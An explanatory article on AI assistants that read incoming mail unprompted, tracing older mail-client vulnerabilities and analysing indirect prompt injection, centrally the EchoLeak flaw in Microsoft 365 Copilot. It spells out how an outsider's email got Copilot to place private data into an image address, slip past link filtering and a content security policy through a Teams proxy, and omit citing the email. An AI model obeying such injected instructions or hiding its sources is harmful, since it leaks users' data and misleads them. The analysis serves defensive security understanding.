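# AI assistants that read incoming messages before anyone has looked at them

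## How an assistant comes to read a message first

An ambient assistant is an AI program that reads a person's incoming messages, invitations, files or chats without the person handing it each item. The large email providers now build such assistants into their products. In Gmail, Google's Gemini models summarise long threads and compile a to-do list from new mail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy to go with Outlook, Word and Teams, ranks emails by importance and answers questions from the mailbox's contents. Apple Mail automatically shows summaries in the inbox. All of these rely on a large language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of text and answers by continuing whatever text it receives.

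Earlier assistants mostly waited for a request. Until May 2025, people reading Gmail on a phone had to tap a button to get a summary. Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025) introduced summaries that appeared automatically at the top of longer threads and updated as replies arrived. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, presented Gmail, which has 3 billion users, as a "personal, proactive inbox assistant". On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began extending the thread summaries to all adult users of Workspace, its office software for companies and schools.

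This arrangement lets a stranger send text to a model that can access the recipient's private data. It also means that everyone who writes to such a mailbox, whatever their intentions, has their words processed by software they never chose to address.

### Context and retrieval

A language model works only from its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces an answer or chooses an action. The context usually holds instructions from the provider, the user's request, and any emails or documents the surrounding software has added. A mailbox may hold a hundred thousand emails, too many to add at once, so the software has to pick. In a step called retrieval, it searches mail and files and copies the passages it finds into the context. An assistant has "read" an email, in this sense, once any part of it enters the context, even if the mail program still shows it as unread.

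For Microsoft 365 Copilot, a well-documented example, Microsoft builds an index of a customer's mail and files in advance. Part of the index works by keyword, like an ordinary search engine. The rest is "semantic", meaning that the software turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search then looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed", so the user doesn't need to remember the colleague's wording.

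When a user types a question in Outlook, for example, Copilot searches the index and Microsoft Graph, the service that links an organisation's mail, files, calendars and contacts. It adds what it finds to the question and sends the enlarged text to the language model. The model returns an answer, Copilot uses Graph and the index again to process it, and the result appears in Outlook. The user sees the question and the result but not the enlarged text, which may include a stranger's words a few lines from the user's own.

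Copilot acts on the user's behalf and, as Microsoft explains, can reach only what that user may already open. This permission check keeps one employee's assistant out of another employee's files. It doesn't stop Copilot from reading a stranger's email, because the user is entitled to read their own mail and the check doesn't consider who wrote it.

### Three triggers

A trigger is the event that makes an assistant read an item. Current products use three triggers: the item's arrival, a schedule, and a question from the user, which may be unrelated to the item.

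Outlook has the clearest documented case of an assistant reading messages on arrival. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, Copilot reviews emails "as they arrive" and rates each as high, normal or low priority, based on factors that include the people on the thread, their job titles and the content. It does this in parallel with delivery, so the mail isn't delayed. In the message list, a brief summary replaces the first line of the email, so the recipient sees Copilot's account of the message before any of its body. The feature works only for people who have turned it on, and it skips meeting invitations, messages with very little content, quarantined mail, mail that a rule sends to a subfolder, and encrypted mail whose content it cannot see.

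Gmail's automatic thread summaries are a slightly different case, by Google's description, because they appear after the recipient has decided to open the thread. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* describes the summary as appearing "when you open a thread". It is placed above the messages, so it comes before the recipient has read them. If no summary appears, the user can click a button to request one, and Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* explains how to do this on a computer. Neither help page specifies when Gemini reads the thread, which may be before the recipient opens it.

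Some assistants read messages on a schedule. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* advertises a "Monday Brief", for which Gemini scans the inbox every Monday at 9:00, recaps the past week's email, proposes a to-do list and blocks out time in the calendar. Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated routines, includes a ready-made one that goes through unread emails, typically every weekday morning, and posts a summary to the user's chat. Events such as an email from a particular person can also start a routine, so the same tool can read messages as they arrive.

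Google says of Tasks that Gemini "does not read your emails indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. That is fair in that the user decides whether to run the task, but if the task is to review last week's mail, Gemini reads whatever anyone chose to send that week.

AI Inbox, the briefing page in Gmail, is harder to classify. It has separate lists of suggested to-dos and topics to catch up on. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* says the page draws only on the Primary tab and leaves out spam, attachments and encrypted mail. Google gives no timetable, though the page has a Refresh button. A new user may wait up to seven days for the first items, which suggests that Gemini prepares the briefing in the background rather than when the user opens the page. It is probably best described as scheduled reading, with timing that the user doesn't set. Google added draft replies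 in May, according to *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Yulie Kwon Kim, 2026). *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reported that AI Inbox reached paying Workspace customers in October, though only in the United States and in English.

People want this for good reason. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) had inboxes of over 100,000 emails and had ignored most of Google's earlier AI features. AI Inbox picked out a warning about unauthorised parking from an email whose subject line announced only a new post on a community wall. The reviewer got dozens of those a month and would likely have skipped it. The feature was useful there precisely because it had gone into the body of a message that its owner might never have opened. (It was also erratic.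 The reviewer and a partner sometimes received the same email and AI Inbox highlighted it for only one of them.)

The remaining trigger is a user's question about something other than the message. When a Copilot user asks about a project, Copilot runs the search described above, which may retrieve any email in the mailbox. Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks which invoices from a supplier are still outstanding and Gmail draws its answer from several conversations. In both cases the user starts the search but does not choose which emails the model reads.

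### One email, delivered at 9:00

Suppose a cleaning company emails a quote to the office manager of a firm it has not dealt with before. The manager never opens the email.

If the firm uses Outlook and the manager has turned prioritising on, Copilot processes the email at about the time it arrives and puts a one-line summary of the quote in the message list. The manager may read that summary while scrolling past, without seeing a sentence that the cleaning company wrote.

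If the firm uses Gmail, no thread summary appears, because nobody opens the message and a single short email isn't a long thread. AI Inbox might still list the quote as something to answer if Gmail has filed it under Primary. If the manager then chooses "Mark all as read" on that topic, the email will also be marked as read in the ordinary inbox, although no person has looked at it. If the manager has set up the weekday summary of unread mail, Wednesday's summary will include the quote because nobody has opened it.

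Three weeks later, back in Outlook, the manager asks Copilot what the firm pays for cleaning. Copilot searches for passages close in meaning to the question. It finds the current contract, a couple of invoices and, quite possibly, the quote in the stranger's email, which the manager may not know exists. All of these go into Copilot's context.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose the cleaning company, honest so far, had included a sentence in its email telling the assistant to do something the manager never asked for. If the model acts on that sentence, the company has carried out an indirect prompt injection, meaning it has placed text in content that a model then treats as an instruction. The injection is "indirect" because the text reaches the assistant through the email, without the company typing anything into the assistant.

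Instructions in a stranger's email can influence a model because it receives the provider's rules, the user's question and the email as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers can put labels around the email and train the model to treat the labelled text as material to summarise. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and although a trained model usually treats the text between them as intended, this is never guaranteed. Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that this also causes the problem because they cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source.

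Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Willison also complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to produce something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that the worst outcome is embarrassment for the vendor, but prompt injection puts users at risk when they have done nothing unusual.

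Microsoft, which calls the attack cross-prompt injection, lists several defences for Copilot. Classifiers look for hostile text and block it, a person must start or approve actions that could send content out, and the company removes routes for data to leave that the product doesn't need. Microsoft adds that an attacker can get no further than the user's own permissions. That is a real limit in a shared file system, but it helps less with a mailbox, given how much sensitive material people keep in their mail. On classifiers, Willison observes that vendors like to advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. The objection seems right where the attacker can keep rewording and resending an email.

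### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data when a system combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Without any one of these, this form of data theft fails, but an injected instruction can still do other harm. For example, it can make the assistant write a misleading summary, which deceives the reader without sending anything outside.

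A mailbox assistant is designed to read both private data and untrusted content. Contracts, medical letters and password resets pass through email, and the assistant is of little use if it cannot see them. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it. A provider cannot exclude either kind of content and still offer a mailbox assistant.

That leaves the exit route, which is any way that data the assistant has read can reach an outsider. The obvious one is sending a message, but displaying an image can be one too. When a program displays an image stored on someone else's server, it has to request the image, and the request can carry information to whoever runs the server. A link that the user clicks can do the same. So an assistant that only writes summaries and can't send anything may still have an exit route if the window showing the summary loads images or displays clickable links.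 Willison's list of products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to several more in the weeks before June 2025, and includes products from Google, Microsoft, Slack and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the exit route, which left the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions unchanged.

The products differ in how much they expose. When Outlook prioritises a message, it produces a label, a short summary and a few lines of reasoning. Gemini Tasks can draft replies, send emails and act in other applications once the user has connected them. Gemini Spark, the round-the-clock agent that Kim announced in May 2026, is designed to ask before it sends an email or adds a calendar event. That is a sensible safeguard for those two actions, but it would not stop data from leaving by a route that nobody thought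 of as an action, such as an image loading.

### What "zero-click" means

Security researchers describe some of these attacks as zero-click, meaning that the victim need not open, click or approve the hostile item. The victim may still have to do something else. One attack described as zero-click was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs reported in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) explains that it relied on the user asking Copilot an innocent question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. The user doesn't have to ask anything if the assistant reads messages as they arrive, and if it reads them on a schedule, the user may have done no more than set up a routine months earlier.

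SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw that researchers at the security company Varonis found, required the victim to click a malicious link once. According to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that click could expose emails, meeting data, security codes and private files. A zero-click attack doesn't need even that, so the standard advice to leave suspicious emails unopened and their links alone gives no protection against it. The number of clicks required is a poor guide to how much an attacker can take. It is also a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds, because a model may respond differently to the same text on different runs, and it is no indication of whether any criminal has tried the attack.

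### Sender, recipient, administrator, provider

The provider, such as Google or Microsoft, has the most control over what happens to an email. It decides which triggers exist, what goes into the index, which exit routes stay open and each feature's default setting (Gmail's thread summaries are on by default). The administrator, who runs the accounts of an employer or a school, can disable Gemini features in Gmail for everyone there. Microsoft gives its customers less control over indexing. An administrator can exclude particular SharePoint sites, where an organisation keeps shared files, but Microsoft does not let anyone switch off the semantic index. The recipient chooses among the options that the provider and the administrator leave available.

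Senders have hardly any say in whether an assistant reads their email. No setting lets them control it, whether they are an attacker who wants the assistant to read the email or a client, patient or cousin who may never have thought about it or might prefer that it didn't. Encryption is the closest substitute. Copilot cannot read email under the two encryption schemes that Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* names, and AI Inbox does not support encrypted mail, but both sender and recipient have to prepare for encryption in advance. A sender can also keep a message out of Outlook's prioritising by marking it as low importance, though Microsoft presumably didn't intend the marking for that purpose.

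## Mail software that acted on unopened messages, 1999 to 2023

Mail programs acted on unopened messages long before anyone added an AI assistant to them. They displayed a message in a preview pane, fetched its pictures, scanned it for viruses or triggered a reminder included in it, all before the recipient had chosen to open it. At some point, each of these features had a weakness that outsiders could exploit, and vendors fixed most of these weaknesses well. Whether the same fixes can protect an ambient assistant depends on what the vendors changed.

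### Worms in the preview pane

In March 1999 the Melissa virus clogged email systems around the world, but it ran only if the recipient double-clicked an attachment. Many people escaped it by deleting the email, CBS News recalled later that year in a report on a new worm, BubbleBoy. BubbleBoy had no attachment. Singapore's National Computer Board warned that it ran when a user opened the email in Outlook or displayed it in the preview pane of Outlook Express, a simpler Microsoft mail program. Someone who clicked once on the message to delete it could have set off the worm.

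The automatic step here was displaying the message. Emails often use HTML, the language of web pages, and both mail programs used Internet Explorer to show them. Internet Explorer could also run scripts, which are small programs inside a page. Microsoft had wrongly marked one component as safe for scripts to use, although it could create and change files on the computer. A hostile email could therefore alter Windows and then mail copies of itself to other people.

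Microsoft (1999) had released a patch on 31 August, more than two months before BubbleBoy appeared. The patch removed the component's "safe" marking, so Internet Explorer asked the user before loading it. BubbleBoy seems to have done little damage. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency centre, had received no direct reports of BubbleBoy infections when it published *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000) in June. Kak, a worm that used the same component, did spread. CERT/CC began receiving reports of it in late February 2000 and was still receiving them nine months after Microsoft's patch, but gave no total.

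The patch also left the dangerous component in place, so a user who answered yes to the prompt could still let a hostile script write files. Mail programs eventually removed scripts from messages altogether, which closed this route regardless of the user's answer. *I never signed up for this!* (Englehardt, Han and Narayanan, 2018) reports that mail programs by then invariably stripped JavaScript, the web's main scripting language, before showing an email.

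### Images that reported back

Mail programs that removed scripts usually kept images, which can be used to monitor readers. *The Web Bug FAQ* (Smith, 1999) described "web bugs", images placed in a web page or an email for this purpose. They are typically a single pixel in size, so the reader doesn't see them.

A sender can track an email by including an image stored on a server and giving each recipient's copy a slightly different address. When a mail program loads the image, the server records which recipient opened the message, when, and from what network address. Writing for Google, de Kloet (2009) explained in *Now displaying images in messages from your contacts* that spammers used this to find out which email addresses were real.

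Ordinary companies took up the method on a large scale. Englehardt and colleagues built a program that signed up for mailing lists on thousands of websites and collected 12,618 emails from 902 senders. Of these emails, 70% contained items that popular blocking lists class as trackers. When the researchers simulated a person viewing the emails, about 29% passed that person's email address to at least one outside company, and they judged most of these leaks to be intentional. The emails were commercial mailings, so they show how such senders behaved but are weak evidence of the share of tracked messages in a real person's mailbox.

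Vendors tried three remedies, the simplest of which was to stop loading the images. Microsoft did this for Hotmail in May 2003 and for messages from unknown senders in its MSN service in June, according to Internet News' *MSN 8 Update Targets Web Beacons* (2003). Outlook 2003 and Gmail also blocked images by default. If the program doesn't request an image, the sender learns nothing, but the reader has to click a button to see, in de Kloet's example, a photo of a newborn niece. In 2009 Gmail began making an exception for people's contacts. Classic Outlook, the older desktop version, still blocks pictures by default, and Microsoft's *Block or unblock automatic picture downloads in classic Outlook email messages* lists tracking among the reasons.

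Gmail stopped blocking images in December 2013. Rae-Grant (2013), in *Images Now Showing*, announced that Gmail would display all images automatically and fetch them through Google's own proxy servers. The sender's server would then receive a request from Google, without the reader's network address, and Google would check the image for known malware.

The proxy did not hide when a recipient opened a message. On the day of the announcement, Valsorda (2013), in *How the new Gmail image proxy works*, tested it with an email containing an image from a private server. The server received no request when the email arrived on a phone or when Valsorda looked at the inbox on a computer, but it received one as soon as Valsorda opened the message. For anyone who had relied on the old image block, the new default hid their location but let senders see when they read their mail. Google acknowledges in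 its current help page, *Turn images on or off in Gmail*, that senders may sometimes know whether a recipient has opened an email containing an image.

Apple's remedy, announced in June 2021, was to fetch the images early, so that the request would not reveal when the message was read. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, had already described how a mail server can hide when the user reads by fetching everything on receipt. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that the Mail app downloads remote content in the background whether or not the person engages with the email. The request passes through two relays run by different organisations. The first organisation knows the reader's network address but not the content, and the second knows the content but not the address. The feature was optional at launch, according to MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels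 With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021).

Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" is in principle the best of the three, because the reader sees the pictures and the sender can't tell whether anyone looked. But it may not always work. Cardwell, in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, tested it on two iPhones and found that Mail fetched nothing in the background, even after hours, and then loaded every image when Cardwell opened the email. Cardwell reported this to Apple in early 2025, and Apple closed the case, saying the feature worked as expected. Cardwell doesn't know whether other people's phones behave the same way, so the test may reflect one unusual set-up.

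### A flaw in the virus scanner

Antivirus software has to examine files that nobody has vetted, including those in unopened mail. On 6 May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, discovered that attackers could break into a computer through Windows Defender's scanning engine. CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2017-0290.

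Part of the engine interpreted anything that looked like JavaScript to judge whether it was dangerous. It ran with the highest privileges on the machine and without a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. An attacker could use a specially made file to take over the engine during the scan, then install programs, delete data or create new accounts.

The triggers were much like those of today's assistants. The engine scanned files automatically if real-time protection was on; otherwise, the attacker had to wait for the next scheduled scan. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), from the security team that serves the European Union's institutions, adds that the victim did not need to read the email or open its attachments. Microsoft (2017) was less clear, covering both email and instant messages in one sentence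 that mentioned scanning when the file is opened. But Microsoft also listed Exchange Server, which many organisations use to receive mail, among the affected products, so CERT-EU's account is probably safer to rely on.

The flaw exposed most Windows computers, but it has no known victims. Microsoft had heard of no attacks when it published its advisory on Monday 8 May, and by October 2018 it still had not seen attackers target Windows Defender in practice. The quick repair must have helped. Microsoft issued it two days after the discovery, and the engine's built-in updater installed it within 48 hours, usually without any action by users or administrators. Kak's victims could also get a patch, but they had to know about it and install it themselves.

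That update fixed one flaw. In October 2018, Microsoft added a more general protection by making it possible to run the scanner inside a sandbox. Engineers split the software into two parts and put the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives, in a process with few privileges. They kept disinfection in the privileged part so that an attacker who took over the sandboxed part could not use disinfection to alter programs. Their main worry was performance, and they had to keep communication between the two parts to a minimum. Not every user can count on the sandbox even now, since Microsoft's current documentation gives instructions for turning it on manually.

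### A reminder with a sound

Outlook on Windows lets people choose a sound to go with a reminder. Until March 2023, a message from someone else could also set that sound. An attacker could name a sound file on a distant server, and when the reminder fell due, Outlook would contact the server to get it, sending a scrambled form of the user's login credentials. The attacker could use these to log in to another system as the user, or try to work out the password from them. Outlook had to be open, but the victim didn't have to touch the message, as Microsoft explains in its guide to investigating the attacks.

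State-linked attackers found this flaw, CVE-2023-23397, before Microsoft did. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first known use to 18 March 2022, when someone sent such an email to the State Migration Service of Ukraine. Unit 42 and Microsoft both attribute the attacks to a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 20 months the group targeted at least 30 organisations in 14 nations, including defence and foreign ministries, pipeline operators and a NATO rapid-deployment corps.

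Those are targets, and Unit 42 does not say how many of the attempts succeeded, but some did. In one case that Microsoft's responders investigated, the intruders had changed the permissions on mailbox folders so that they could keep reading the mail after the victim reset the password.

Microsoft (2023) released a fix on 14 March, after Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the attacks. Outlook now plays a reminder sound only if the file is on the user's own computer or a trusted network. Exchange also deletes the field that names the sound whenever a message arrives or leaves. The first change requires software to decide which locations to trust, and in May Microsoft had to fix a bypass that the internet company Akamai had found. Deleting the field is more robust because it requires no such decision.

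The GRU group began a second campaign the day after the patch and ran a third until October 2023, presumably hoping to reach organisations that hadn't updated. The underlying mistake was letting an outsider fill in a setting that belonged to the user. Calendar programs do something similar when they add invitations that nobody has accepted, which later gave outsiders a way to reach Google's Gemini.

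### Why spam filters cause so little trouble

Despite these cases, it can be reasonable for software to read mail before its owner does. Spam filters do this, and few people would want a mailbox without one. O'Reilly's *Helping Users Avoid Junk E-Mail Messages in Outlook 2003* describes how Outlook 2003 came with its junk filter switched on and set to catch only the most obvious cases. Gmail scans every message for suspicious content. These filters process both strangers' messages and private letters without the senders' agreement.

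Spam filters are tolerable because their output is so limited. A filter decides whether a message goes to the inbox or the junk folder, and sometimes whether to take a further precaution. For instance, when Gmail finds a message suspicious, it holds back the images and asks the reader whether to show them. A spammer who fools the filter gets an advertisement into the inbox. The opposite error can be worse, because a genuine job offer may sit in the junk folder until it expires. But neither error sends the contents of the mailbox to a stranger, because the filter writes no text and its verdict can't include anything copied from other messages.

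The virus scanner's intended output was just as narrow, since it only had to decide whether a file was harmful, but the 2017 flaw still offered attackers control of the whole computer. A narrow output protects people only if the software can't do anything else, even after hostile input has compromised it. Microsoft's sandbox was meant to limit what a compromised scanner could do.

Outlook's AI prioritising gives messages a rating and a one-line summary. The rating can only be high, normal or low, so, as with a spam verdict, a hostile sender has little to exploit and can at worst get a message ranked too high or too low. The summary is free text, so a sender who can influence it can show the reader a false statement under Microsoft's name.

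### Instructions that look like any other sentence

One advantage of the older repairs was that the dangerous item was always recognisable by its form. HTML marks where a script begins and ends, a remote image has a web address, and the reminder sound had its own named field. A mail program can find and delete these items without understanding the message, and the recipient can still read the rest.

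Instructions in ordinary language have no distinctive form. "Please send me last year's figures" is an instruction, and much business email consists of similar sentences. A filter that removed every request from the cleaning company's quote would delete "Please reply by Friday", which the office manager needs to see, and would miss an instruction phrased as a statement of fact. The wording often doesn't show whether a sentence is an attack, because that depends on who wrote it, whether it is aimed at the assistant or the reader, and whether the user would want it carried out.

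Many programmers nevertheless expect prompt injection to be brought under control, as happened with SQL injection, the database attack after which Willison named it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against that expectation in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous. The two attacks look alike because in both, data ends up working as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in one telling the model to approve that CV.

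Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves marked gaps for the data, and the database engine never treats what goes into a gap as a command. This works for any input, including attacks nobody has thought of. A language model allows no such repair because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers do have defences, such as labels and training, but David C regards them as attempts to impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't contain it.

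David C suggests another comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The Outlook reminder flaw fits this description well, since Outlook presented its user's credentials to a server because a stranger's message had named it. Microsoft could fix that flaw by removing the field that named the server, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

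David C writes only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never have a complete fix, so models built differently might still allow one. But the older cases support this warning. Even where the danger had a recognisable form, users clicked through prompts and Akamai found a way around the reminder patch. Those defects, however, were limited in number, and a programmer could fix each one permanently.

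SQL injection also took a long time to fade. Security researchers first described it in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of their owners had protected them. A decade of break-ins then led to better defaults. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies add language models to most of their software. If it does, there would be no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop it.

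### Which repairs still apply

Mailbox assistants also need isolation, but in a different form. The scanner's sandbox keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. A sandbox would do little for a mailbox assistant, because the private mail is already in the model's context next to the stranger's text. The reading of strangers' mail has to be separated from the power to search or act. David C recommends a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to those of that party.

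Applied strictly, the rule would often stop a mailbox assistant from combining messages from different senders, which is much of what people want it to do. The cleaning company, for example, has no right to see the firm's current cleaning contract, so Copilot could not have gone on to read that contract once the company's quote was in the context. The office manager would have had to ask about the two separately. The rule is less restrictive when a provider applies it to actions, by withholding the ability to send mail or change files whenever a stranger's text is in the context.

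Safe defaults carry over more easily to assistants because they don't depend on how a model works. Valsorda pointed out that most users keep the default settings, and the scanner's sandbox doesn't protect people who never switch it on. Assistants have an advantage over the mail programs of 1999 because they run largely on the provider's servers, where the provider can change a default or close an exit route for data for everyone at once.

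The history of images is the most directly useful part, although two of its three remedies fail for AI assistants. The sender of a tracking image has to fix its address before sending, so the image can reveal only that someone opened the message. An assistant can compose an image address after reading private mail and include some of that mail in it. In the Copilot flaw EchoLeak, an automatically loaded image sent data out in this way. A proxy like Gmail's would hide the user's location but still deliver the request, with the private data inside it, to the attacker's server. Fetching images early, as Apple does, would only deliver the data sooner. Loading images only when the user asks for them, as Hotmail began doing in 2003, does work.

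## EchoLeak and ReLeak: unread emails and Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that allowed an outsider to steal a company's private data by emailing one of its employees. Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It began repairs in the spring, completed them in May and published an advisory on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University.

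In December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws of this kind in Copilot under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had again fixed the flaws before they became public. Comparing the two disclosures gives a rough idea of what Microsoft fixed in the year and a half between them.

### From delivery to leak

An EchoLeak attack began with an email to an employee from any outside address. The email contained only text, so ordinary mail security had no malicious attachment to catch. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. If the email matched the question closely enough, retrieval copied part of it into Copilot's context, along with relevant internal messages and files. The model then followed the attacker's instructions in the email, picking out sensitive details from the internal material and writing them into the address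 of an image in its answer. When the answer appeared on the screen, the employee's browser requested the image, sending the details to the attacker's server.

An attacker can't know what an employee will ask Copilot, so it might never have retrieved the email. Aim Labs wrote its test email to match a range of common office questions, and found that Copilot retrieved it for several topics. The researchers gave no success rate, so it is unclear how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

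The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context. Aim Labs lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than the whole mailbox. The data exposed in a single exchange would depend largely on what the employee had asked about. A question about parental leave would presumably have exposed less than one about a merger.

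### Four safeguards that failed

Microsoft had a classifier intended to stop hostile text before it reached the model. It missed the test email because the instructions seemed meant for the employee who received it. Aim Labs concedes that such an email is inherently difficult to detect, and adds that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train a classifier, are scarce. As with the cleaning company's quote earlier, the difficulty is that business email is full of legitimate requests.

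Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, so that nobody could click on one and send data to a stranger. The filter recognised the usual way of writing links and images but missed a less common way of writing each. Willison gives Microsoft some credit for having the filter. The gap was an ordinary programming oversight that a programmer could fix by adding the missing forms.

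The next safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the places from which a web page may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, so the browser should have refused the request. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other addresses. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar path through SharePoint, but kept looking because that path worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

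Finally, Copilot normally cites the items it has used in an answer, and a citation might have led the employee to wonder why an unfamiliar email was relevant. The test email included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot didn't cite it. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image.

The classifier and the citations relied on a model to treat text correctly. Link removal and the image restriction were fixed rules that didn't depend on the model, and they failed because they were incomplete.

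### How severe was it?

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, according to the copy of the public record in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard set of questions about a flaw. In both assessments, an attacker could work over the internet, without an account, and do serious damage to confidentiality. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the harm would extend beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could tamper with some data.

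Neither score measures how likely an attack was. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation on 14 June 2025, according to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral write that prompt injection was largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak wasn't a breach either, but a demonstration that worked against a real product, and Willison's list of earlier cases shows that it wasn't the first of its kind.

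Aim Labs counters that in the earlier demonstrations, the user had to point the chatbot at the hostile material, or the attacker could take only a very restricted kind of data. EchoLeak had neither limit, so it seems to be a practical advance in a known type of attack.

### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step of the attack, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The idea is based on the principle of least privilege, which says that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. On this view, an email from outside the company should have no influence over material from inside it.

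Willison sees this as the original flaw behind prompt injection, which is that a model can't weigh text by its source. He doesn't think it is a new pattern or that it needs its own name.

The researchers defend the term with an example from older software. "Buffer overflow" covers many ways of writing too much data into a program's memory. Engineers who singled out one of them, the stack overflow, could design a specific protection for it called a stack canary. This is a known value placed in memory that the program checks for changes. Aim Labs hopes a narrower name will help developers find a similarly specific protection against this kind of injection.

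Willison is right about the novelty. Aim Labs itself compares the attack to a program with few privileges that uses those of a more privileged one, which is very close to the confused deputy that David C described. The term might still be useful because it directs attention away from the email's wording, which a classifier has to judge for signs of hostility. A developer who thinks in terms of scope would ask whether an outsider's text can affect inside data at all, and could try to enforce the answer using provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from.

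The comparison with canaries is weaker. A program can check a canary by comparing two values, but a model's context contains no such value to show which sentence influenced the answer. Aim Labs also had a commercial reason to name a new threat, since it advised organisations that wanted protection to use the real-time guardrails it had developed against scope violations.

### Zero clicks and one question

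Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability and stressed that it didn't rely on any specific behaviour by the victim. Reddy and Gujral still assume, as a condition for the attack, that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally.

Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a Brazilian summary, likewise states both that the ReLeak attacks needed no action by the victim and that Copilot processed the hostile instructions when the user made a legitimate request.

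The official CVSS scores don't settle whether EchoLeak required the victim to do anything. The scores record whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part, and for EchoLeak both Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database answered no. Read literally, that answer is doubtful, since somebody had to ask Copilot a question. The two disagreed about SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw in which the victim had to click a link. Microsoft scored it 6.5, citing the required click as a reason for the modest score, while the database scored it 7.5 and recorded that no interaction was necessary, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. If the database can record a one-click attack as needing no interaction, that part of its scoring is weak evidence.

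The zero-click label is defensible as a warning to employees, because Copilot is made for answering questions and no training course could sensibly tell people not to ask it any. But the label is incomplete as a description of who was exposed. The risk fell on people who used Copilot, and the attacker had to wait until they did, so they unknowingly chose the timing.

### Microsoft's account of its defences

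In July, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) published an explanation of how it deals with indirect prompt injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically.

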